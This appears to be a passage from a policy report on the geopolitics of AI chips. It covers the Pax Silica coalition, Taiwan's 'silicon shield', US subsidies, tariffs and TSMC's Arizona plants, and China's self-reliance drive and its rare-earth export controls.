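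Critics also object on security grounds. *Luzon Economic Corridor and Pax Silica* (Padilla, 2026) argues that the project would tie the Philippines to the American war industry without guaranteeing any transfer of technology. Other critics warn that the factories could become targets, a reasonable concern after Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Luzon is also the closest of the main Philippine islands to Taiwan, so a war over Taiwan could easily disrupt a factory meant to back up the region's supply chains.

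Ragas argues in *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* that the same connection is an advantage, because Manila could use its new economic importance to win stronger defence commitments. He compares this with Taiwan's use of its chip industry in diplomacy. But Taiwan makes chips that nobody else can make in similar numbers, and allies would have much less reason to fight for a zone that produces ordinary components.

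The dispute has grown since the spring, when the Philippine Daily Inquirer called for a transparent review in its editorial *Pax Silica* (2026). *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested in November around a regional summit that President Trump attended. One prisoners' support group counted 306 arrests in a single day. A zone that depends on the current government's support may not look very secure to a company planning a factory to run for thirty years.

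### Dependence on China or on the United States

Pax Silica could reduce its members' dependence on China while increasing their dependence on the United States, because they rely on the two countries for different goods. Members mostly need China for refined minerals, magnets and cheap components, and American companies for chip designs, cloud services and frontier models. A new refinery in Australia would make Japan less vulnerable to a Chinese embargo without making it more dependent on the United States. An Indian ministry that adopts the full American stack becomes more dependent on the United States, whether or not it ever bought from China.

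Some supporters count this second effect as a benefit. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* argues that countries which build on American chips, clouds and models will face switching costs for decades. This lock-in may hold an alliance together, but it also fits what the declaration calls excessive dependence.

Membership has not protected any country from American controls so far. The June order on Anthropic's models made no exception for the coalition's members. On 16 November, one day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, BIS listed Singapore among five countries with a high risk of chip diversion. The UAE and Qatar obtained their chips through separate deals with Washington. Access to American compute evidently depends much more on those deals and on BIS's judgement than on membership in Pax Silica.

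The risk also varies between members. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply things American chip companies cannot do without, so cutting them off would hurt the United States. Paraguay and the Philippines have no comparable leverage. A promise to consult members, or to give them several months' notice, before restricting chips or models would help these countries more than another declaration, but it would make it harder for Washington to act in an emergency like the one it believed it faced in June.

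### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, China proposed its own grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, to coordinate rules on AI and help developing countries use it. Pax Silica is mainly about who supplies the hardware and who may invest in it, so the two rival groupings overlap less than one might expect.

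Governments are an obvious audience for China's offer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that they were the only group to put capacity-building first in consultations before a 2026 international meeting on AI governance. Most other participants put safety first. China can also offer open-weight models, while the American exports programme mostly offers products for sale.

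Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both organisations. Singapore has long traded with both the United States and China and has much to lose from choosing between them, while Kazakhstan borders China and exports minerals that both sides want. Dual membership places little burden on them while Pax Silica's commitments remain voluntary. It also complicates the charge that Washington is building an "exclusive small circle", made in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

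The San Francisco group, which also includes Singapore, is closer to that description. If its working groups agree on common rules for protecting technology, Singapore may have to restrict what its companies and universities share with Chinese partners. Reuters reported in August that Washington planned to tell its partners to pick sides in the AI race. A government can belong to both organisations only as long as neither Washington nor Beijing makes it choose.

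## Taiwan: chip production, reshoring and deterrence of war

The US government wants to depend less on Taiwanese chip factories because a war could close them. Many people in Taiwan think this dependence helps to prevent such a war. Both positions are reasonable, since China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. But each factory built in Arizona could make Taiwan more vulnerable to attack, even as it protects Americans from a chip shortage.

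Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that in 2022 Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for making processors and other logic chips on processes below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the rest. Taiwan's share of leading AI chips is higher, since TSMC makes nearly all of them and most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan. Advanced packaging is at least as concentrated, because TSMC only began building its first American plant for it in 2026.

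### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A war or blockade would stop most Taiwanese chip production.
2. China's economy would suffer, because its manufacturers need Taiwanese chips too.
3. The United States, Japan and Europe would also suffer, which gives them a reason to defend Taiwan.
4. Chinese leaders foresee the economic damage and the foreign intervention, and decide that an attack would cost too much.

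The first step of the argument, that TSMC's plants would be a poor prize for China, is the strongest. Even if China captured the plants intact, it would probably get few advanced chips out of them. They need regular servicing by foreign toolmakers such as ASML, as well as a constant supply of chemicals, spare parts and electricity, and Taiwan imports almost all of its energy. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that a Dutch lithography machine, rather than an aircraft carrier, will deter the next war over Taiwan.

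American export controls may make Taiwan's chip plants a more attractive target for China. The controls already keep the best Taiwanese-made AI chips from most Chinese buyers, while American AI companies rely on TSMC for nearly all of theirs. If the plants stopped production, both countries would lose, but China might catch up in AI. A government that cares about its relative position could see this as a benefit of war. The controls therefore weaken the argument that Taiwan's chip production deters an attack, though China would still have something to lose because its factories use many older Taiwanese chips.

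The third step assumes that foreign governments would fight for chips. The 2025 US security strategy mentions Taiwan's chip industry, but it says Taiwan matters mostly because of its location. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that the shield could become a trap for the United States. Fighting would also be a poor way to save the factories, since the war would probably shut them down in its first days.

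The usual objection to the fourth step is that leaders may accept huge economic losses for a political goal. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its trade with Europe and explicit threats of sanctions. Unification with Taiwan is at least as important to the Chinese Communist Party as Ukraine is to Russia's leaders, and a Taiwanese declaration of independence might provoke an attack almost regardless of the economic damage. But the prospect of such losses may still discourage a war that Beijing could postpone.

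History can't show whether Taiwan's chip production deters China from invading. China has not invaded since TSMC was founded in 1987, but it did not invade in the four decades before that either. The difficulty of landing an army across 130 kilometres of sea and the risk of fighting the United States would explain the peace just as well.

The shield is also weaker against limited pressure. China's coast guard could inspect ships bound for Taiwan but let chip exports through. Foreign governments would then have little economic reason to intervene, while Taiwan gradually lost control of its trade.

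### What a blockade or war might cost

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2022, blockade | Taiwan's trade with the world stops; no sanctions, military response or wider knock-on effects | Well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024, blockade | China cuts Taiwan off from trade for a year | 5% of world output in the first year |
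| Bloomberg Economics, 2024, war | China invades, the United States joins, the fighting stays in the region and China loses much of its trade | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output |

Lost chip supply accounts for much of the damage. In Rhodium Group's scenario, companies that need chips could lose as much as $1.6 trillion in revenue a year. In Bloomberg's war scenario, output falls by 40% in Taiwan, 16.7% in China and 6.7% in the United States.

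China loses far more than the United States in these estimates, which seems to support the silicon shield, but a large part of China's loss comes from the assumption that its main trading partners stop trading with it. China would lose less if they hesitated, and Beijing may well expect them to. All three estimates also predate most of the current boom in AI data centres, so they probably understate how much a chip shortage would now hurt the United States.

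### Subsidies and the government's stake in Intel

The American share of world chipmaking capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022. The CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, provided $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) found that by January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans. TSMC's award was the largest, at $11.6 billion including loans. Companies receive the money as they reach agreed milestones, so these are maximum amounts.

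Chipmakers can also claim a tax credit, which Congress raised in 2025 from 25% to 35% of the cost of building and equipping a plant. The credit may matter more than the grants, because on a $20 billion plant it could be worth up to $7 billion, more than TSMC's entire grant. But it applies only to plants that begin construction before the end of 2026, which may be one reason TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona plant on 4 December.

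The subsidies probably had some effect. A 2026 working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of the money in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. But customers seem to matter at least as much. Intel postponed its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030 and has said it may cancel the factory if it cannot find more customers. TSMC brought forward its second Arizona factory from 2028 to 2027 because of demand for AI.

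In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's awards into a 9.9% stake, for $8.9 billion in federal money. The government can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories, a provision that Intel's finance chief said was meant to discourage a sale. Intel is the only American company trying to make the most advanced processors. Because it develops its manufacturing processes in the United States, its factories would depend less on Taiwan in a war than TSMC's would.

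But the deal also released Intel from the construction milestones in its original commercial award, which were the government's clearest means of making Intel build. The government's stake does not bring Intel customers, although Nvidia agreed a month later to work with Intel on some products. The stake also gives the government a financial interest in TSMC's competitor while it is setting tariffs that affect TSMC.

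More recent subsidies are for other bottlenecks. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes $874 million in proposed awards to seven companies for technologies such as packaging, memory and optical links between chips. Cytera welcomes the change because the United States will never make everything itself. The sum is small, but packaging matters because a processor made in Arizona is of little use in an emergency if it has to be packaged in Taiwan.

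### Tariffs with a large exemption

President Trump has argued that tariffs are a better incentive than grants. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced chips under Section 232, a law that allows import restrictions on national security grounds. Stan (2026) explains in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the tariff covers only AI processors within certain limits on performance and memory bandwidth. It exempts chips for American data centres and six other uses.

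The exemption removes most of the tariff's effect. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States almost tariff-free in the first half of the year. A Commerce Department review due on 1 July was meant to help decide whether to keep the exemption, but the department had not published it by late August.

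Officials have since threatened much more. In September, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American production (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). In December, Trump spoke of rates up to 300% for companies that do not build in the United States (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*).

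A broad tariff would raise the price of compute, which the administration wants more of. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members would pay much of the tariff, estimates that ending the data centre exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year. It also expects companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. These estimates may be too high, but American factories cannot yet replace the imports, so for several years the tariff would fall mostly on American AI companies.

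Export controls can also hinder reshoring. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK Hynix, planned to spend about $45 billion on two memory plants in New York, funded partly by revenue from an expanded factory in Dalian, China. Lee reports that Solidigm dropped the New York plants after the US government did not approve more American equipment for Dalian. SK Hynix is still building a $4 billion packaging plant for high-bandwidth memory in Indiana, with mass production planned for late 2029.

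### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's planned investment in the United States has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. At the December groundbreaking, Trump put the total at $365 billion. TSMC corrected him, saying it was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

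TSMC names its processes roughly by size in nanometres, from N4 down to N2, followed by A16 and A14.

| Arizona plant | Process | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First factory | N4 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second factory | N3 | Building complete, volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third factory | N2 and A16 | Equipment due from September 2027, volume production planned by the end of the decade |
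| Fourth factory | N2 or newer | Site preparation had begun by July |
| Fifth factory | Not announced | Construction began on 4 December, with no production date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction |

TSMC's first Arizona factory is making more than 100 million chips for Apple this year, and its yield (the share of chips that work) is comparable to that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan. It can also make Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but their successor, Vera Rubin, uses the N3 process, which Arizona will not run in volume until late 2027. These dates come mainly from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

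The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* expects about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below to be in Arizona once the company finishes every announced factory. TSMC has not said when that will be. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new plants and equipment worldwide in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026). If half of that went to Arizona every year, $265 billion would last:

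**$265 billion ÷ $31 billion a year ≈ 8.5 years**

TSMC has already spent some of the money and may increase its budget, but the full programme seems likely to run well into the 2030s. Making chips abroad also costs more, and TSMC expects this to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next few years.

### The 2026 trade agreement

The United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on 15 January 2026. In it, Taiwanese companies promised $250 billion of direct investment in American chipmaking, energy and AI, and Taiwan's government promised to guarantee up to $250 billion of credit for further investment. In return, the United States capped its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and promised favourable treatment under any Section 232 tariffs on chips.

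The chip terms reward companies for building. While a Taiwanese company is constructing an American plant, it may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the Section 232 tariff. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. For a plant that can process 20,000 wafers a month, that means:

**During construction: 2.5 × 20,000 = 50,000 wafers a month free of the tariff**

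**After completion: 1.5 × 20,000 = 30,000 wafers a month free of the tariff**

The company could then supply American customers with 50,000 wafers a month, 60% of them from Taiwan. The agreement therefore rests on the assumption that Taiwan will remain the larger supplier. The allowance is worth little for now because most imports are already exempt from the tariff, but it would be very valuable if Trump imposed the broad tariff he has threatened.

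The second part, the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, followed on 12 February. If its legislature approved, Taiwan would remove or reduce 99% of its tariff barriers to American goods, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). The US Supreme Court then struck down the reciprocal tariffs that Taiwan had negotiated to reduce. The ruling did not affect Section 232, so the United States kept its main threat against Taiwan's chip industry. By May, Washington had cut some tariffs on Taiwanese goods, but the February agreement was still pending, according to NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open*.

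It is hard to say how much investment the bargain produced. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) describes TSMC's July increase as a result of the January deal, but it also quotes TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, attributing the increase to strong demand from American customers. TSMC needed to expand because of demand, and tariff threats probably affected its choice of location.

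### What Taiwan keeps at home

Taiwan's government has tried to satisfy Washington without losing the most valuable parts of its chip industry. A law passed in April 2025 bars TSMC from taking its newest process abroad and requires government approval for its overseas projects, according to *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* (Tom's Hardware). Officials later said they would require overseas plants to stay two generations behind those in Taiwan.

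The law delays transfers more than it prevents them. TSMC plans to start making A14 chips in Taiwan in 2028, which would make it easier to approve N2 production in Arizona around the end of the decade. AMD also plans to use A14 in Arizona eventually, but Taiwan would first have to move to a newer process. The rule depends on the government's willingness to refuse transfers, which would be difficult if the United States made a particular process a condition of tariff relief or arms sales.

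Other measures are meant to keep know-how from China. Since 2022, Taiwan's National Security Act has allowed prison sentences of up to 12 years for stealing core technologies on behalf of hostile foreign forces. In June 2025 Taiwan also began to require licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC. It is harder to stop experienced people from moving to a friendly country. Lo Wei-jen, a TSMC senior vice-president, left for Intel, which is partly owned by the US government, and Taiwan can hardly treat Intel as it would treat Huawei.

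### Does reshoring weaken the deterrent?

Forecasts of where chips will be made differ widely. Trump said in October that the United States would soon have 50% of the world's chip capacity. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that he did not know how Trump had calculated this, and that Taiwan would still have 70 to 80% in 2035. *嫌台湾太远，美军方砸钱推芯片回流* (程, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports the exchange. Kung presumably meant advanced chips, since Taiwan makes a much smaller share of all chips. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association projected in 2024 that Taiwan would have 47% of capacity below 10 nanometres in 2032 and the United States 28%. That category includes older processes that will be easier to find outside Taiwan by then.

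Even the finished Arizona plants would not make the United States independent. TSMC earns about three quarters of its revenue from North American customers. If they use a similar share of its most advanced capacity, Arizona could meet at most:

**30% ÷ 75% = 40% of their demand**

That would keep the most urgent military and AI projects supplied, but the loss of Taiwan would still cause a severe shortage. The Arizona plants would also be cut off from TSMC's research centre and many of its engineers. American interest in Taiwan's factories will hardly shrink before 2030, and may grow as AI spending rises. It could shrink noticeably in the 2030s, especially if Intel and Samsung also succeed in the United States. A former TSMC engineer on Taipei's city council, quoted by 程, fears that the shield could erode within two to five years. The factories' importance to the United States seems unlikely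 to fall that quickly, although political confidence in Taiwan could.

Lutnick has argued that reshoring would make Taiwan safer. In September 2025 he said that the United States could not defend the island if Taiwan made 95% of the chips that Americans needed to do it, and proposed dividing production equally between the two countries. The argument has some merit, since a government that would run out of chips within months might accept Beijing's terms in a blockade, while one with factories at home could hold out longer. But chip production in Arizona also reduces one of the American motives for helping Taiwan. That loss may be modest, since the 2025 strategy values Taiwan mostly for its location, though a president who thought mainly in terms of trade could give it more weight.

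TSMC's Arizona plants have little effect on how much China would lose in a war over Taiwan. Those losses will fall if Chinese factories can make substitutes for Taiwanese chips. If Beijing expects both China and the United States to need Taiwan less in the 2030s, it has a reason to wait. Taiwan's chip industry might therefore discourage an attack now by making a later one look less damaging to China.

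This gives Taiwan some years to strengthen its other defences. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that Feith, the former US official who favours tighter chip controls, called Taiwan's place in the AI supply chain irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. He also warned against spending too little on asymmetric defence, meaning relatively cheap weapons such as sea mines, mobile missiles and drones that could stop a larger force. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Taiwan is developing drones alongside its chip industry in the hope that both will deter Beijing. Drones that can sink landing ships deter by denial, so they would still deter an invasion even if American data centres used only chips made in the United States.

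## China: self-reliance, adoption across the economy and mineral export controls

China would lose less in a war over Taiwan if chips from its own factories could replace Taiwanese ones. Its government wanted this self-reliance long before the AI boom and now pursues it across the AI supply chain. It also wants Chinese companies, schools and hospitals to adopt AI quickly, and uses its control of minerals to discourage other governments from cutting China off.

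### Self-reliance as a security doctrine

In 2014 Xi Jinping introduced what officials call the "holistic" approach to national security. It originally covered eleven fields, such as the military, the economy, technology and natural resources, and officials have since added others, including AI. The official formula describes political security (above all the Communist Party's hold on power) as fundamental and economic security as the foundation.

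The Chinese government (2025) restated the doctrine in a white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*. It committed itself to "independence and self-reliance" and objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", presumably a reference to American export controls. But its own doctrine defines national security very broadly, to include culture, ecology and the deep sea.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, turns the doctrine into policy for the years to 2030. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that it is the first five-year plan since the US imposed its chip controls. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the chapter on economic security covers food, energy, minerals, financial risk and cybersecurity, while chips and compute come under science and the digital economy.

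Chinese planners promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and other fields where the country depends on foreign suppliers. They also want AI hardware and software that China controls, and they intend to study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out its AI adoption policy, AI Plus, in August 2025 (State Council, 2025). The policy is meant to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its main targets are for "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

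The State Council does not explain whether this means 70% of people, companies or products. The devices include AI-equipped phones, cars and watches, so China could get much of the way to 70% as people replace their old phones. By June 2025, 515 million people in China were using generative AI, according to the China Internet Network Information Center. That is about 37% of the population, but usage figures don't measure whether factories or hospitals have become more productive.

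The *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a related industrial policy translated by CSET, calls for selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". Ministries can also meet this target without much change in how most factories work.

AI Plus calls for better AI chips, supporting software and a national computing network. It barely mentions military use. The closest passage, on public safety, calls for officials to improve their ability to use AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". The Five-Year Plan is much more explicit about the armed forces.

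### Paying for chips and finding them customers

China's best-known chip subsidy is the "Big Fund", a state investment fund that buys shares in chip companies. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 round, worth about $47.5 billion, was larger than the $39 billion that the CHIPS Act provided for American factories. In 2022 Chinese investigators detained several of the fund's managers on suspicion of corruption.

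Private American spending is larger still. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's (2026) testimony to a US House committee. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. China also has a $138 billion national venture fund, with robots among its main targets, but it cannot use extra money to buy chipmaking machines that foreign governments block from sale to China.

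The government also creates customers for Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. The Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres with Chinese chips. A Huawei system needs about 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia one, so at half price its electricity would cost:

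**2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 times as much**

The subsidy therefore shifts most of the extra cost of inefficient chips from buyers to taxpayers. It helps Huawei, but the pressure to buy Chinese chips can slow the companies that build models. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips after officials encouraged it to, but went back to Nvidia's because of technical problems.

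| Measure of Chinese chip production | Figure in Chan's testimony | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms' share of China's AI chip market in 2025 | Nearly 41%, about half of it Huawei's | Washington and Beijing both restricted Nvidia's sales that year |
| Huawei's output of the Ascend 950PR in 2026 | 750,000 | A plan, and each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best |
| Cambricon's output of AI chips in 2026 | 500,000 | A plan |
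| Output of advanced wafers | A fivefold increase within one to two years | A target, with low yields so far |

Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market, so the change is large. But market share rises when a government keeps a competitor out, even if the local product is no better. Counting chips can mislead as well. The Institute for Progress's highest estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is the equivalent of 160,000 Nvidia B300s. If Huawei really makes 750,000 chips, each would be worth on average no more than:

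**160,000 ÷ 750,000 ≈ 0.21 of a B300**

Chan identifies the factories as the main bottleneck. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to draw the finest patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment. Every extra exposure costs money and can introduce faults. SMIC is testing a Chinese-made version of the older equipment. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but its commercial use is probably years away.

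### A national computing network

Chinese planners also want to make better use of the chips the country already has. Under a scheme called "East Data, West Computing", companies on the east coast send work to data centres in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. The Five-Year Plan adds government purchases of computing services, common standards for connecting data centres, and a national platform to monitor spare capacity and match it with customers.

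Local governments and investors built many data centres in 2023 and 2024 without securing customers. Chinese media reports cited by MIT Technology Review in 2025 suggested that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. A sharing platform could make some of it available to small companies that need a few dozen chips.

The network cannot make scattered data centres work as one large computer, though, because delays between distant sites would leave the chips waiting for each other's data. Chips from different makers also need different software. The network is therefore better suited to running models, especially when a delay of a few seconds is acceptable, than to training them.

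The planners also mention exploring "offshore computing power infrastructure". If they mean data centres abroad that use American chips, the US remote-access rule of November 2026 has made that plan much harder to carry out.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, factories and researchers between the armed forces and the civilian economy. Xi made it a national strategy in the 2010s. Officials use the name less often now, perhaps because it alarmed foreign governments, but the Five-Year Plan continues the policy under the heading "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". The plan calls for easier military adoption of civilian technology and compatible military and civilian standards. It also requires all major infrastructure to meet defence requirements, a rule that could apply to data centres.

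In another chapter, China promises faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and of ways to counter them. The defence publisher Janes describes the goal as "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, autonomous systems and networks. The plan does not include an estimate of how much compute this would take.

Civilian companies also win AI-related contracts from China's military. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 2,800 AI-related military contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes won the most contracts, but many of the other winners were newer companies without obvious state ownership.

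Reuters found in October 2025 that military buyers were asking for systems built on DeepSeek's models. In one example, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The researchers did not show that officers who followed the system's advice would win more battles.

The policy means export control officials can rely less on a buyer's civilian status. The US government also wants its armed forces to use commercial AI, but Chinese companies have much less freedom than American ones to refuse to supply the military, and the courts are unlikely to help them if they do.

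### The rare-earth controls of October 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot, which makes the two metals useful in electric cars, missiles and the precise motors of chipmaking machines. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including these two. The controls, which did not mention AI, had quick effects. Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week.

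On 9 October the Ministry of Commerce (2025) went much further. A set of notices added five more rare earths, the equipment and know-how for processing them, some battery materials and industrial diamonds. Notice 61 was the most unusual because it required foreign companies to get Beijing's permission to export certain goods from their own countries. It covered:

- listed rare-earth goods originally produced in China;
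- the same kinds of goods made abroad with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology;
- magnets, parts containing them, and metal targets for coating chips, made abroad with certain Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1% of the product's value.

The second rule closely resembled the American Foreign Direct Product Rule, and CSIS's *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025) describes it as China's first use of that mechanism. The third was a version of what American lawyers call a *de minimis* rule, as Mayer Brown (2025) also noted. Suppose a German company makes a motor part worth $2,000. It would need a Chinese licence to ship the part to the Netherlands if the Chinese rare earths in it were worth:

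**0.1% × $2,000 = $2**

The usual American threshold is 25%, or $500 in this case, though for some technologies the United States sets no minimum. A complete lithography machine costing $200 million might fall outside the Chinese rule, because it would need to contain $200,000 worth of these metals to reach 0.1%, which is probably far more than it does. But its maker would still have to obtain the magnets and motor parts, many of which would be over the limit.

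The ministry would normally refuse licences for foreign armed forces and for anything that could improve "potential military capabilities". It would decide case by case on goods for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the tools and materials for both. It would do the same for research on AI "with potential military uses", which could describe almost any frontier model. The 14-nanometre limit is close to the one the United States applied to Chinese factories in 2022.

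Enforcement would rely on each supplier telling the next what percentage of a product's value came from controlled rare earths. Beijing cannot easily inspect a factory in Germany, but it can stop rare earth sales to that factory. The Five-Year Plan, adopted five months later, promises to resist foreign "long-arm jurisdiction", although Notice 61 itself applies Chinese rules to companies abroad.

### The suspension and what remains in force

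Most of these rules never took effect. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, then met Xi in South Korea on 30 October. In November both governments suspended some of their measures for a year. The law firm Pillsbury lists the Chinese controls that the deal paused and some that it left in place.

| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025 | In force |
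| Licences for five more rare earths and for processing equipment and technology, from October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Licences for foreign-made goods, from October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Near-total ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States, from December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military, from December 2024 | In force |

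China announced the first extension on 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension would have lapsed (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The rules for foreign companies would now begin on 11 January (Global Trade Alert, *China*). The later extension is for gallium, germanium and antimony (People's Daily Online, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The April licensing requirements remain (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026), so Beijing can still delay shipments of the metals that matter most for high-performance magnets without ending the truce.

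### What the threat achieved

The clearest American concession was to suspend the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule on 30 September 2025, nine days before China's notices, and suspended it as part of the November deal. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027, when the suspension of China's controls also ends. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) describes other measures that the two governments extended in parallel.

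The bargain favored Beijing, which got Washington to suspend a rule already in force in return for postponing rules on foreign-made goods that were not due to start until December. The episode supports Drezner's view that a chokepoint is useful mainly for bargaining, since China probably gained more from threatening to close this one than it would have from closing it.

But the threat has not stopped all new American controls. BIS released its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, a week after both sides extended the truce. Eight days later, China still extended the suspension on gallium and germanium. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, called this "continued goodwill" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Beijing may also be saving the threat for measures it cares about more, such as the MATCH Act's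 limits on chipmaking tools.

Like American cut-offs, the threat of Chinese ones drives customers towards other suppliers. Analysts cited in Caixin's *China’s Latest Rare Earth Clampdown Will Hit Foreign Defense, Chip Firms Hard* (2025) expected the October controls to speed up American efforts at self-sufficiency, which had begun in earnest after the April controls. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for two of its products for ten years. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50, so Chinese producers cannot bankrupt the company by cutting prices.

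However, the guarantee is for neodymium and praseodymium, which China's April licences do not cover. Dysprosium and terbium are much harder to replace. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a nearly $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals. A stockpile can help within months, while a new mine takes about eight years. China will therefore probably keep much of its leverage into the 2030s, though an embargo would do less immediate damage once the targeted countries have reserves.

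### Adoption or the frontier

Chan argues that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that improves many industries, and that they are not trying to win a race to artificial general intelligence. The Five-Year Plan does call for "exploring pathways towards general AI", but it devotes far more space to using AI in factories, schools and government offices. If this is the right priority, a country whose models are several months behind could still gain more national power from AI than the leader.

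The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that technologies such as electricity and computers shift the balance of power by spreading slowly through many industries. In his view, the country that spreads them best therefore gains more than the one that dominates the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically because, in Ding's account, it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could put new machinery to work across industries.

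In earlier research, Ding found that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and he warned that outsiders therefore overestimated its power. He does not conclude that China will win. AI Plus looks like an attempt to correct this weakness in spreading technology. Its success will depend more on whether medium-sized manufacturers can find people who know how to use AI than on the number of smart devices.

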